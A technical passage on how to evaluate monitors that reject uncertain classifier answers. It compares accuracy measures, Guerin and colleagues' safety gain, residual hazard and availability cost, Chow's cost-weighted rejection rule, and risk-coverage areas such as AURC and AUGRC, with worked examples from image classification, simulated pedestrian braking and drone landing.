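Each of the four break-even conditions sets a threshold for rejection precision. For accuracy with fallback, the threshold is the fallback's error rate on the rejected inputs. The table applies each condition to the example, where rejection precision is 40%.

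| Measure | Threshold that rejection precision must exceed | Threshold in the example | Change from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered accuracy | 100%, so it never rises | 100% | Falls to 0.81 |
| Decision accuracy | One half | 50% | Falls to 0.87 |
| Accepted accuracy | Classifier's error rate | 10% | Rises to 0.953 |
| With a fallback that is right 95% of the time | Fallback's error rate | 5% | Rises to 0.9525 |
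| With a fallback that is right 50% of the time | Fallback's error rate | 50% | Falls to 0.885 |

A claim that a monitor "improves accuracy" therefore means little until its author names the measure.

The measures disagree on real classifiers too. Weiss and Tonella reject an answer when the classifier's highest class score falls below a threshold, which they set to reject roughly one in ten correct answers. They report baseline accuracy, coverage and accepted accuracy. The last two columns below are calculated from those rounded figures, so decision accuracy could be off by up to 0.02. The ImageNet row averages eight classifiers.

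| Ordinary test images | Baseline | Coverage | Accepted | Delivered | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| European road signs | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

In every row, accepted accuracy rose and delivered accuracy fell. Decision accuracy rose for road signs and ImageNet, fell for digits and stayed about the same for CIFAR-10. The digit classifier was wrong on only 4% of the images, while the monitor rejected 12%. That is more than twice the error rate, so even a perfect choice of which 12% to reject would have lowered decision accuracy.

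### Weiss and Tonella's combined score

Because accepted accuracy and coverage usually pull in opposite directions, Weiss and Tonella combine them into one number, S₁. It is their harmonic mean, a type of average that stays low if either value is low:

*S₁ = 2 × accepted accuracy × coverage / (accepted accuracy + coverage)*

(Their 2023 paper calls it a geometric mean, but the published formula is the harmonic one.) An extended version of the study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), also gives a general form with a weight β:

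*S_β = (1 + β²) × accepted accuracy × coverage / (β² × accepted accuracy + coverage)*

A β below 1 gives accepted accuracy more weight than coverage, and a β above 1 does the reverse. In their 2023 paper, Weiss and Tonella use β values of 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows the scores calculated with these values for the example classifier with no monitor, with the example's monitor and with an ideal monitor.

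| System | S₀.₅ | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.978 |
| Monitor in the example | 0.930 | 0.899 | 0.869 |
| Ideal monitor | 0.978 | 0.947 | 0.918 |

S₁ is the same for an ideal monitor as for no monitor. Without a monitor, accepted accuracy is 0.90 and coverage is 1, and an ideal monitor swaps these values. The formula treats the two alike, so the score doesn't change. With β set to 2, the ideal monitor scores worse than no monitor.

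Coverage falls with every rejection, including the justified ones. An ideal monitor for this classifier has to reject 100 answers, which lowers its score.

The same thing happens in Weiss and Tonella's results. For the confidence threshold in the previous table, S₁ is lower with the monitor than without it on all four image collections. For example, it falls from 0.98 to 0.93 on the digits and from 0.85 to 0.81 on ImageNet (the values without a monitor are calculated). If S₁ were used to decide whether to have a monitor, it would contradict their conclusion that any monitor is better than none. They designed it to rank monitored systems against each other. It may work for that, but it is a poor way to compare a monitored classifier with the classifier alone.

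### Metrics that describe only the monitor

Many papers report how well the monitor distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones, using recall and the false alarm rate. Recall is the share of the classifier's errors that the monitor rejects, which is 60 out of 100 in the example, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the monitor rejects, which is 90 out of 900, or 10%.

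These figures are useful for diagnosing a monitor, but its effect on accuracy also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose the monitor kept its 60% recall and 10% false alarm rate with other classifiers. It would raise decision accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 for a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time, but lower it from 0.98 to about 0.89 for one that is wrong 2% of the time. The monitor would improve accuracy only if the classifier were wrong more than about 14% of the time.

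Condessa and colleagues define another measure, rejection quality, as the ratio of wrong to correct answers among the rejected ones, divided by the same ratio among all answers. In the example, it is (60 / 90) / (100 / 900) = 6. Rejection quality also equals recall divided by the false alarm rate. A value above 1 means accepted accuracy rises.

Rejection quality has no upper limit, and it is infinite for a monitor that rejects one wrong answer and nothing else. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to answer, therefore warns against using the measure to compare systems with different rejection rates, because it favours systems that reject very little.

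The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four counts:

*coefficient = (WR × CA − CR × WA) / √[(WR + CR) × (WR + WA) × (CA + CR) × (CA + WA)]*

Ferreira and colleagues use this coefficient to compare monitors with chance. It runs from −1 if every accept-or-reject decision is wrong to 1 if every one is right. In the example, it is (60 × 810 − 90 × 40) / √(150 × 100 × 900 × 850), or 0.42. The researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because a detector can look accurate by always choosing the more common outcome. In the example, a monitor that accepts everything never catches an error, but its decision accuracy is 0.90, higher than the real monitor's 0.87. The coefficient gives it no such advantage, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which evaluators usually record as 0.

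A positive coefficient means rejection precision is higher than the classifier's error rate, which is also the condition for accepted accuracy to rise. A monitor can therefore have a fairly high coefficient and still lower decision accuracy, as the monitor in the example does.

A version of the coefficient also exists for classifiers with many classes. It measures how well the classes that the classifier names match the true ones. If the classes are equally common, and the classifier names each equally often, it simplifies to

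*(accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)*

where *K* is the number of classes. With ten classes, the classifier in the example would have a coefficient of 0.89. It would be a mistake to put this beside the monitor's 0.42 and conclude that the monitor made the system worse. The 0.89 describes a choice among ten classes, and the 0.42 describes a choice between accepting and rejecting. Even a modest monitor may be useful to a good classifier, and the difference between the two figures has no bearing on whether it is.

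An evaluator could make the figures comparable by treating "rejected" as an eleventh class that is never the true class. If the monitor rejects answers evenly across the ten classes, the coefficient then falls from 0.89 to 0.80, much as delivered accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.81. But catching errors barely raises the coefficient, and even an ideal monitor would raise it only from 0.889 to 0.896 (arithmetic).

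In their benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues report that on ordinary German road signs, the classifier has a coefficient of 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor. They conclude that all three monitors performed worse than the classifier alone. The 0.96 must have been calculated over the 43 classes, because a classifier alone makes no accept-or-reject decisions. The lower figures are comparable with it only if they were also calculated over the classes, with rejection as an extra class. In that case, the drop mostly reflects lost answers. If they were calculated over the accept-or-reject decisions instead, the drop is not evidence that the monitors made the system less accurate.

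## Weighing prevented errors against lost answers

A monitor removes both wrong and correct answers, and each accuracy measure combines the two effects into one number. Guerin and colleagues score these effects separately. Safety gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful service the monitor removes. Someone must then decide how much lost service a given gain in safety is worth.

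### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The general definitions are based on the consequences of an answer, because the same mistake can be harmless in one situation and fatal in another. At every moment, the system's situation has two ratings, a mission reward and a safety reward. The designers set the mission reward, which is high when the system is making progress with its task. The safety reward comes from the system's safety analysis and is low when someone is hurt or in danger.

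An answer's safety return is the sum of the safety rewards from the next moment until the end of the run, for example a car journey. Its mission return is the same sum for the mission rewards. The three scores compare these returns for the classifier alone, the monitored classifier and an imaginary perfect classifier:

*SG = average of (safety return with the monitor − safety return of the classifier alone)*

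*RH = average of (safety return of the perfect classifier − safety return with the monitor)*

*AC = average of (mission return of the classifier alone − mission return with the monitor)*

The averages cover every input the system could receive, weighted by how likely each is. SG is negative if the monitor makes the system less safe.

Adding SG and RH cancels the safety return with the monitor, which leaves

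*SG + RH = average of (safety return of the perfect classifier − safety return of the classifier alone)*

The right-hand side is the hazard of the classifier alone, and the monitor has no influence on it. A monitor can only divide that hazard into a part it removes and a part it leaves. (The paper's text introduces this equation as a relation between AC and RH, but the equation itself uses SG.)

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because that would require knowing how the system and its surroundings would behave after every possible answer. Guerin and colleagues therefore replace the full range of inputs with a labelled test set and approximate the true returns with a simple rule. For a classifier, the simplest rule depends only on whether the answer was right and whether the monitor accepted it.

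| Classifier's answer | Monitor | Safety return | Mission return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Rejects | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepts | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 1 | 1 |

Without a monitor, a wrong answer has a safety return of 0. Rejecting it raises the return to 1, so SG is the share of all inputs on which the monitor rejects a wrong answer. Similarly, RH is the share on which it accepts a wrong answer, and AC is the share on which it rejects a correct one. In the 1,000-input example, SG is 0.06, RH is 0.04 and AC is 0.09. SG and RH add up to 0.10, the classifier's error rate.

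SG + RH must be the same for any two monitors tested with the same classifier on the same inputs, so it is a useful check on published results. It also helps interpret changes in SG. When Dario and colleagues disturbed their runway images, SG + RH rose above its original 0.202 in every condition, which means the monitors had more errors to catch.

The simple rule gives a rejected wrong answer the full mission return, although the system receives no answer in that case either. In the example, AC is only 0.09 even though 15% of the inputs go unanswered. The rule also gives every rejection the full safety return, which assumes the fallback is always safe.

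### When prevented errors are worth the rejections

SG and AC are shares of the same inputs, but subtracting one from the other would assume that a prevented error is worth the same as a lost answer. The usual way to avoid that assumption is to assign a weight to each outcome. The idea goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, where worn or smudged print could make a letter ambiguous. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) weighted the consequences of the machine's decisions and looked for the design with the lowest expected total weight.

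Suppose an accepted error carries a penalty of *E*, a rejection carries a penalty of *R*, and an accepted correct answer carries no penalty. If an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expected penalty is *p* × *E* for accepting it and *R* for rejecting it. Rejecting therefore has the lower expected penalty when *p* is greater than *R*/*E*. For instance, if the penalty for an error is five times the penalty for a rejection, the monitor should reject every answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

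The monitor only has to place each answer on the correct side of the threshold, so it doesn't need the exact probability that the answer is right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that in this 20% case, the system should accept the classifier's answer whether it is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

The same costs show whether a whole monitor is worthwhile. Per input, the classifier alone costs *E* × (SG + RH), because it passes on every error. The monitored classifier costs *E* × RH for the errors that remain and *R* × (SG + AC) for the rejections. Subtracting gives the saving:

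*saving per input = E × SG − R × (SG + AC)*

This is positive when

*SG / (SG + AC) > R / E*

The left-hand side is rejection precision. If we ignore the overhead of running it, a monitor is therefore worth using when its rejection precision exceeds *R*/*E*. In the example, rejection precision is 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4, so the monitor is worth using if an error is more than 2.5 times as bad as a rejection.

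Condessa and colleagues prove a more general result that compares any two rejection rates, given the penalty for a rejection relative to that for an error. If one of the rates is zero, the relative penalty at which the two rates break even works out arithmetically to the rejection precision. They applied the result to a landscape image recorded in 200 wavelength bands, to find how small the relative penalty would have to be for rejecting a given share of the pixels to be better than rejecting none.

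An evaluator should also compare the monitor with a system that rejects every input. The table shows the total penalty for each of the three options over the 1,000 inputs, with one rejection counted as a penalty of 1.

| Cost of one error | No monitor | Monitor | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 190 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,150 | 1,000 |

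If errors are little worse than rejections, the system does better without the monitor. If they are far worse, rejecting every answer is better than accepting the 40 errors that the monitor misses. Using the monitor is better than rejecting everything only if the error rate among accepted answers, here 40 / 850 or 4.7%, is below *R*/*E*. The monitor is therefore the best option if an error is between 2.5 and about 21 times as bad as a rejection. The better a monitor separates wrong answers from correct ones, the wider this range. For a monitor that rejects at random, the range is empty, because rejected and accepted answers then have the same error rate.

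### Errors of unequal severity

Errors in reading road signs are rarely equally serious, though so far every error has counted the same. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a car that reads a "speed limit 30" sign as "speed limit 20", which is much less serious than reading a stop sign as "speed limit 30". *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses SG, RH and AC because accuracy, recall and precision count every error as equally hazardous.

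To allow for severity, the evaluator gives each kind of error its own cost and adds up the costs of the errors that the monitor rejected:

*total saving = cost of all the wrong answers rejected − R × number of rejections*

Suppose that 10 of the 100 errors in the example are misread stop signs, which carry a penalty of 50 each, while the other 90 carry a penalty of 2 each. A rejection carries a penalty of 1. The table compares two monitors that both reject 60 wrong answers and 90 correct ones.

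| Misread stop signs rejected | Other errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 51 | 90 | 402 |
| 0 | 60 | 90 | −30 |

Both monitors have an SG of 0.06, an RH of 0.04 and an AC of 0.09 under the simple scoring. But one prevents most of the harm from the classifier's errors, while the other does more harm by rejecting correct answers than it prevents.

Severity also changes which answers a monitor should reject. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states Chow's rule for any set of error losses: the system should reject an answer when its expected loss exceeds the loss from a rejection. Suppose the classifier answers "speed limit 30" with a 3% chance that the sign is really a stop sign. The expected loss is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, so the system should reject the answer. If the classifier answers "speed limit 20" with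 a 30% chance that the limit is really 30, the expected loss is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the system should accept it. A single confidence threshold cannot produce both decisions, because it would have to reject an answer that is 97% likely to be right and accept one that is 70% likely to be right.

Giving every possible confusion its own penalty is a lot of work. The 43 classes of the German road signs, for example, allow 43 × 42 = 1,806 confusions. Sorting them into a few levels of severity is more practical. Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, takes such levels from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. In an illustration, he gives catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible outcomes the weights 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, so each level counts about ten times as much as the next. He also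 allows the penalty for confusing two classes to depend on the direction of the error. In one of his four-class examples, mistaking class 4 for class 1 has a penalty of 16, while the reverse has a penalty of 8.

Petty uses such weights in a "safety score", the share of the total weight that comes from correct answers. Correct answers must therefore have a weight above zero. Otherwise the score is zero however few errors the classifier makes, or undefined if it makes none. Petty lists this as one of the score's problems. Adding up the weights of the errors and rejections instead avoids this problem.

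### Two monitors on CIFAR-10

Guerin and colleagues tried their scores on three systems. The first was the CIFAR-10 classifier from the earlier comparison with random rejection. It classified 79% of the ordinary test images correctly, and its accuracy fell when the researchers added copies with altered brightness. Its two monitors each used an isolation forest, a method that flags points that are easy to separate from the rest of the data. The researchers set both monitors cautiously, with thresholds that would reject 30% of the training images.

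The last two columns of the table are arithmetic from the published scores.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Rejection precision | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 0.377 | 0.324 |
| Classifier's internal values | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The monitor based on internal values has half the availability cost, but its rejection precision equals the classifier's error rate, as it would if the monitor rejected images at random. This is probably because the altered images, on which the classifier was more likely to be wrong, triggered the monitor less often than ordinary ones. It rejected only 22.8% of the test images, although its threshold would have rejected 30% of the training images.

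The auto-encoder monitor is worth using only if an error is between about 2.7 and 3.7 times as harmful as a rejection. Above that range, rejecting every answer would be better, because 27% of the answers the monitor accepted were wrong.

### Braking for pedestrians

In the second system, the same monitor looked good or bad depending on what the researchers counted. They used the driving simulator CARLA to simulate a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. An object detector marks each pedestrian it finds with a box, and the car brakes if a box overlaps a danger zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image's contrast is too low, which can indicate fog or a faulty camera, or if boxes appear suddenly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations with twelve kinds of disturbance, such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

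One study first scored each image separately, counting it as an error if the object detector missed an object or marked one that wasn't there. It then scored the drives, using collisions to measure safety and the time the car was moving to measure availability.

| What the researchers counted | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

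The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors on individual images (0.187 / 0.247) and rejected few correct answers. When the results were counted by drive instead, it prevented half of the accidents but cut driving time by 80%.

The availability cost rose so much because an alarm stopped the car and ended the drive, so the car earned no mission reward for the rest of the run. A false alarm affects only one frame when the monitor is scored by image, but near the beginning of a drive it loses the reward from almost all of the 220 time steps. Even a modest false-alarm rate therefore becomes serious. If each image had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, more than half of all drives would end within 11 images (1 − 0.935^11 ≈ 52%). In practice, alarms tend to cluster, so this calculation overstates the effect, but it also leaves out alarms on images with genuine detection errors,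 which stopped the car as well.

The safety gain fell because most detection errors don't lead to an accident. A detector might miss a pedestrian on the pavement, or mark a nonexistent one far from the danger zone. Catching such an error raises SG when the researchers count images, but doesn't prevent a collision. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point in their survey. They describe replaying scenarios with and without the monitor to find out which interventions prevented an accident and which were unnecessary.

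The monitor looks even worse when the random baseline is applied to the drives. Leaving the car parked for a randomly chosen 80% of the drives would have prevented about 80% of the accidents, whereas the monitor prevented 50% for the same loss of driving time. Using the monitor is therefore never the best option, however bad an accident is compared with a lost drive. If an accident is less than about seven times as bad as a lost drive, the car should run without the monitor, and if it is worse than that, the car should stay parked (own calculation).

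These figures rest on about eight collisions (an accident rate of 15% in 53 simulations), of which the monitor prevented about four, so one collision more or less would have changed the result noticeably. The large loss of driving time is harder to explain by chance. The simulation also placed a pedestrian in the car's way every time, which makes accidents much more common than on a real road.

### Landing a drone

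The third system chooses an emergency landing place for a drone that can no longer determine its position. A network labels each pixel in the drone's camera image as building, road, car, tree, low vegetation, person or background. The system then proposes circular landing zones with no road or building pixels and selects the one with the lowest hazard score. To save time, the network works on a lower-resolution image. The monitor checks each proposed zone again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds any road or building pixels. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

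Guerin and colleagues tested the system on 420 images, 70 originals and five disturbed versions of each. They left out AC because the only purpose of an emergency landing is to protect people. They scored the monitor first on whether it rejected unsafe zones, and then on how safe the drone's final choice of zone was.

| What the researchers counted | SG | RH |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 |
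| Safety of the selected landing | 0.108 | 0.212 |

SG fell from 0.805 to 0.108, partly because the scale changed. When the researchers counted zones, SG and RH added up to exactly 1. Shares of all proposed zones would do so only if every zone were unsafe, so these were probably shares of the unsafe zones alone, which would make 0.805 the monitor's recall. When the researchers scored the selected landing, SG and RH added up to 0.320, so the monitor removed about 34% of the hazard (0.108 / 0.320). The fairer comparison is between 80.5% and 34%, which is still a large gap.

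One reason for the gap is that the drone lands in only one place, so rejecting an unsafe zone improves the landing only if the drone would otherwise have selected that zone. Another reason, according to the researchers, is that the monitor may reject the only safe zone, and the drone may then have to land somewhere worse or open its parachute above a road. Scoring the selected landing includes these mistakes, which a count of rejected unsafe zones ignores, so the safety gain can be negative when the monitor rejects good zones.

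### When a rejection is itself unsafe

The drone example shows that a rejection can reduce safety as well as service, and braking can do the same. Gharib and Bondavalli, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, note that braking for a pedestrian who isn't there could cause a life-threatening accident, though failing to see a real pedestrian is worse. In CARLA, the monitored car stopped instantly and safely every time, so this danger could not affect the scores.

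The cost rule can include it. Suppose that a share *h* of rejections leads to harm as serious as an accepted error. The average cost of a rejection then rises from *R* to *R* + *h* × *E*, and the monitor pays when

*rejection precision > R / E + h*

If 10% of emergency stops caused an accident as bad as the one the monitor was meant to prevent, the required rejection precision would be ten percentage points higher. As *E* grows, *R*/*E* shrinks towards zero, but *h* stays the same. This limits the common argument that any number of false alarms is acceptable when errors are catastrophic. The example's monitor, with a rejection precision of 40%, would do more harm than good if more than 40% of its rejections caused as much harm as the errors it was meant to prevent, however severe those errors were.

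Setting *R* to zero and *h* to the fallback's error rate on the rejected inputs gives the earlier condition for a fallback that produces answers.

The danger of a rejection may also depend on what the input shows. Gharib and Bondavalli propose a pedestrian detector with two thresholds on its score. It reports a pedestrian when the score is above the higher threshold, reports none when the score is below the lower one, and makes no prediction in between. They count the unanswered cases with a real pedestrian separately from those without, because the two may not be equally dangerous. A missing prediction is far more dangerous when someone is in the road if the car responds by driving on, but it may be more dangerous when the road is clear if the car responds by braking.

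### The objection that the weights are subjective

Someone has to choose *E* and *R*, and different values can reverse the conclusion about whether a monitor helps. Every accuracy measure also implicitly sets a ratio between the penalty for an error and the penalty for a rejection, so it isn't more objective just because nobody has to choose *E* and *R*. The ratio follows from the rejection precision at which the measure breaks even.

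| Measure | Cost of an error at which a monitor breaks even, in rejections |
|---|---|
| Delivered accuracy | 1 |
| Decision accuracy | 2 |
| Accepted accuracy | 1 / classifier's error rate, which is 10 in the example |

The ratio for accepted accuracy varies with the classifier's error rate. It would be 5 for a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time and 50 for one that is wrong 2% of the time, although an error might have the same consequences for both.

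Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, make the hidden weight visible. They give each correct answer a value of 1, each rejection 0 and each wrong answer −ω, where ω is a penalty that depends on the application:

*value per input = (correct answers accepted − ω × wrong answers accepted) / number of inputs*

When ω is zero, a wrong answer is no worse than a rejection, and the formula becomes ordinary accuracy. The penalty is the same ratio minus one (ω = *E*/*R* − 1). In the example, the classifier's value is 0.90 − 0.10ω alone and 0.81 − 0.04ω with the monitor. These are equal when ω is 1.5, which again means that an error is 2.5 times as bad as a rejection.

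Casati and colleagues point out that a classifier with 1% accuracy can be worth more than one with 99% accuracy when wrong answers carry a large penalty. With a penalty of 200, a classifier that is right 99% of the time and accepts all its answers has a value of 0.99 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01. A classifier that is right on only 1% of inputs, but whose monitor rejects everything else, has a value of 0.01.

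They also suggest plotting the value for a range of penalties instead of settling on one. If one system is at least as good as another at every penalty for which it has positive value, it is the better choice for any application that fits the formula, and nobody needs to agree on the weights. If the lines cross, as they do in the example, the plot shows which penalties favour the monitor. People who disagree about exactly how bad an error is may still agree that it is worse than 2.5 rejections.

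Sometimes even a rough ratio is hard to set. Franc and colleagues mention cases in which errors and rejections have different physical units, as when one causes injuries and the other causes delays. They describe two alternatives. A developer can limit the average cost of accepted errors and accept as many answers as that limit allows, or set a minimum coverage and make that average as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy in both cases, as in Chow's model, is to reject an answer when its expected cost is above some threshold. In Chow's model that threshold is the cost of a rejection, so a developer who sets a target instead has still chosen a weight, which anyone can work out from the threshold.

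Weights can also come from evidence. *How do you feel?* (2023), a study of software that detects hate speech, took them from a survey. A correct "hateful" answer was worth 18.15 and a correct "harmless" answer 36.32. A wrong "hateful" answer was worth −16.69, a wrong "harmless" answer −28.08 and a rejected answer 4.82. With these values, the system should reject a "hateful" answer if it is more than 38% likely to be wrong, and a "harmless" answer if it is more than 49% likely to be wrong (calculated here). The weights also affected which of three models delivered the most value. When only wrong answers lost value, the least accurate model ranked first on familiar data.

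A survey lets others examine the judgement behind the weights, but it doesn't remove that judgement, because people who receive abusive messages may value the outcomes differently from those who moderate them. The more serious risk is that a developer chooses the weights after seeing the results, since almost any monitor that beats random rejection looks worthwhile at some ratio of weights. Developers can prevent this by fixing the ratio before the test or by reporting the full range of ratios at which the monitor is worthwhile.

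## Comparing monitors at different rejection rates

Rejection precision, safety gain and availability cost describe a monitor at one setting. Most monitors score each answer, then accept or reject it by comparing the score with a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more answers, which usually prevents more errors but also loses more correct answers. If two monitors reject different shares of the inputs, these measures can't show which one better distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones.

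### The error-coverage curve

Suppose a classifier answers ten inputs and gets three wrong. Monitor A scores each answer, and a higher score means more confidence that the answer is right. The evaluator sorts the answers from highest score to lowest, then lowers the threshold so that the monitor accepts one more answer at each step.

| Answers accepted | Score of the newest | Newest answer | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted |
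|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Correct | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Wrong | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Correct | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Correct | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | Correct | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | Correct | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.81 | Correct | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.74 | Correct | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.62 | Wrong | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the error-coverage curve, which researchers usually call the risk-coverage curve. Its right-hand end, at 100% coverage, shows the classifier's error without the monitor.

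Random rejection gives a flat line at 30%, the classifier's error rate. A perfect monitor would accept the seven correct answers first, so its curve stays at zero up to 70% coverage and then has to rise. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the formula for this curve in terms of accuracy. Rewritten for errors, with *a* as the classifier's accuracy and *c* as coverage, it is

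*lowest possible error rate = 0 if c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c if c > a*

At 80% coverage, the perfect monitor's error rate is 1 − 0.7/0.8 = 12.5%. Monitor A matches that rate, but at 20% and 30% coverage it does worse than random rejection.

Several answers often share a score, and no threshold can separate them. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, averages over every possible order of the tied answers, so the result doesn't depend on how the file is sorted.

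### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, called AURC. For a finite test, this is the average of the error rates in the last column. A lower AURC is better, and Monitor A scores 0.224, compared with 0.300 for the lottery and 0.065 for the perfect monitor.

Suppose monitor B scores the same ten answers and ranks the three wrong ones fifth, sixth and eighth. Its area is 0.183, so it appears better than A.

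| Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted by A | Wrong answers accepted by B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |

B is better at low coverage and worse at high coverage. At 80% coverage, it accepts all three errors and rejects two correct answers, which is worse than chance. It has the smaller area because AURC gives much more weight to errors near the top of the list. A wrong answer in first place adds 1 to the error rate at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, totalling 2.93 over the ten steps, compared with only 0.1 for a wrong answer in last place.

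The imbalance grows with the size of the test. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025), which is mainly about training classifiers, gives the weight of an error in a large test as −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of answers with a lower score. By this formula, an error with a higher score than 99% of the answers counts nearly seven times as much as one in the middle of the list.

### Counting accepted errors among all inputs

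Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the error rate among accepted answers is the wrong quantity to average across thresholds. This rate is useful to someone acting on an accepted answer, but it ignores rejected inputs, and its denominator, the number of accepted answers, changes with the threshold.

They propose averaging the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the monitor accepts, which they call the generalized risk. This is the same quantity as the residual hazard (RH) in the simplest scoring, so the area under its curve, AUGRC, is the average residual hazard over all thresholds. A wrong answer in first place now adds one-tenth at all ten steps, and one in last place adds one-tenth at a single step, so the weights fall evenly from 10 to 1. Monitor A scores 0.12 and monitor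 B scores 0.14, which reverses their order.

The new area also has a simple relation to an older measure. The ROC curve plots recall (the share of errors rejected) against the false alarm rate (the share of correct answers rejected) as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The toy set has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Monitor A orders 15 of them correctly and monitor B 13, so their ROC areas are 0.71 and 0.62. Traub and colleagues show that

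*AUGRC = (1 − ROC area) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²*

This gives 0.105 for A and 0.125 for B. The step-by-step averages are each 0.015 higher only because the test is so small.

Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of area matters in practice by ranking 13 scoring methods on six image collections. Changing the area changed the top three methods on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, AURC favoured one method over another that had both a more accurate classifier and a better ordering of answers. This happened because a handful of the 446 errors had very high scores. Many of those images turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled, and accepting an answer that is wrong only according to a faulty label is hardly the monitor's mistake.

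The two areas don't always disagree this much. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that they ranked its methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The study kept the older measure because it focused mainly on low coverage. That is a fair reason, but comparing the methods at low coverage would be more direct than using either area.

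Evaluations in both areas usually count all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have identical error-coverage curves even though one makes much more serious errors. It also proves that AURC can favour one system when weighting errors by severity would favour the other. With Traub and colleagues' measure, an evaluator can replace the count of errors with their severity, which addresses the problem if someone has assigned severity values.

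### When the classifiers differ

If two monitors are used on the same frozen classifier, accuracy is the same for both, so by the formula above, the ROC area and AUGRC rank them in the same order. The ROC area becomes misleading when building a monitor changes the classifier.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, and its monitor has an ROC area of 0.80. A new training method, meant to produce better monitor scores, makes the classifier wrong on another 100 inputs. The monitor scores all of these below every correct answer and ranks the original errors as well as before. The ROC area rises to 0.90 because half of the errors are now trivial to detect. But the system has not improved, since it accepts the same original errors as before and has 100 fewer correct answers to give. AUGRC, for which lower is better, rises from 0.023 to 0.036.

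Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and found a published example. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to estimate how reliable each answer is. Its developers compared it with a simpler method, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the class scores. ConfidNet had the better ROC area on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. However, dropout also made the classifier more accurate, which the ROC area does not measure. The table gives both error-coverage areas in thousandths, with AURC from Jaeger and colleagues and AUGRC from Traub and colleagues.

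| Method | CIFAR-10, AURC | CIFAR-10, AUGRC | CIFAR-100, AURC | CIFAR-100, AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 5.32 | 4.70 | 72.7 | 57.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.23 | 4.56 | 67.0 | 53.1 |

Dropout has the best result in every column, though its lead on CIFAR-10 is small. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for this kind of comparison. Three of the four later worked on the paper that criticised it, but their original conclusion still holds under the new measure in this comparison.

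They also found that rounding can worsen the results of the simplest baseline, the confidence threshold. Computers store class scores with limited precision, so very high scores round to exactly 1 and their order is lost. With a large pretrained network on CIFAR-10, switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit ones reduced AURC from 3.48 to 0.95 thousandths. A new monitor could therefore beat the 32-bit baseline merely because of rounding.

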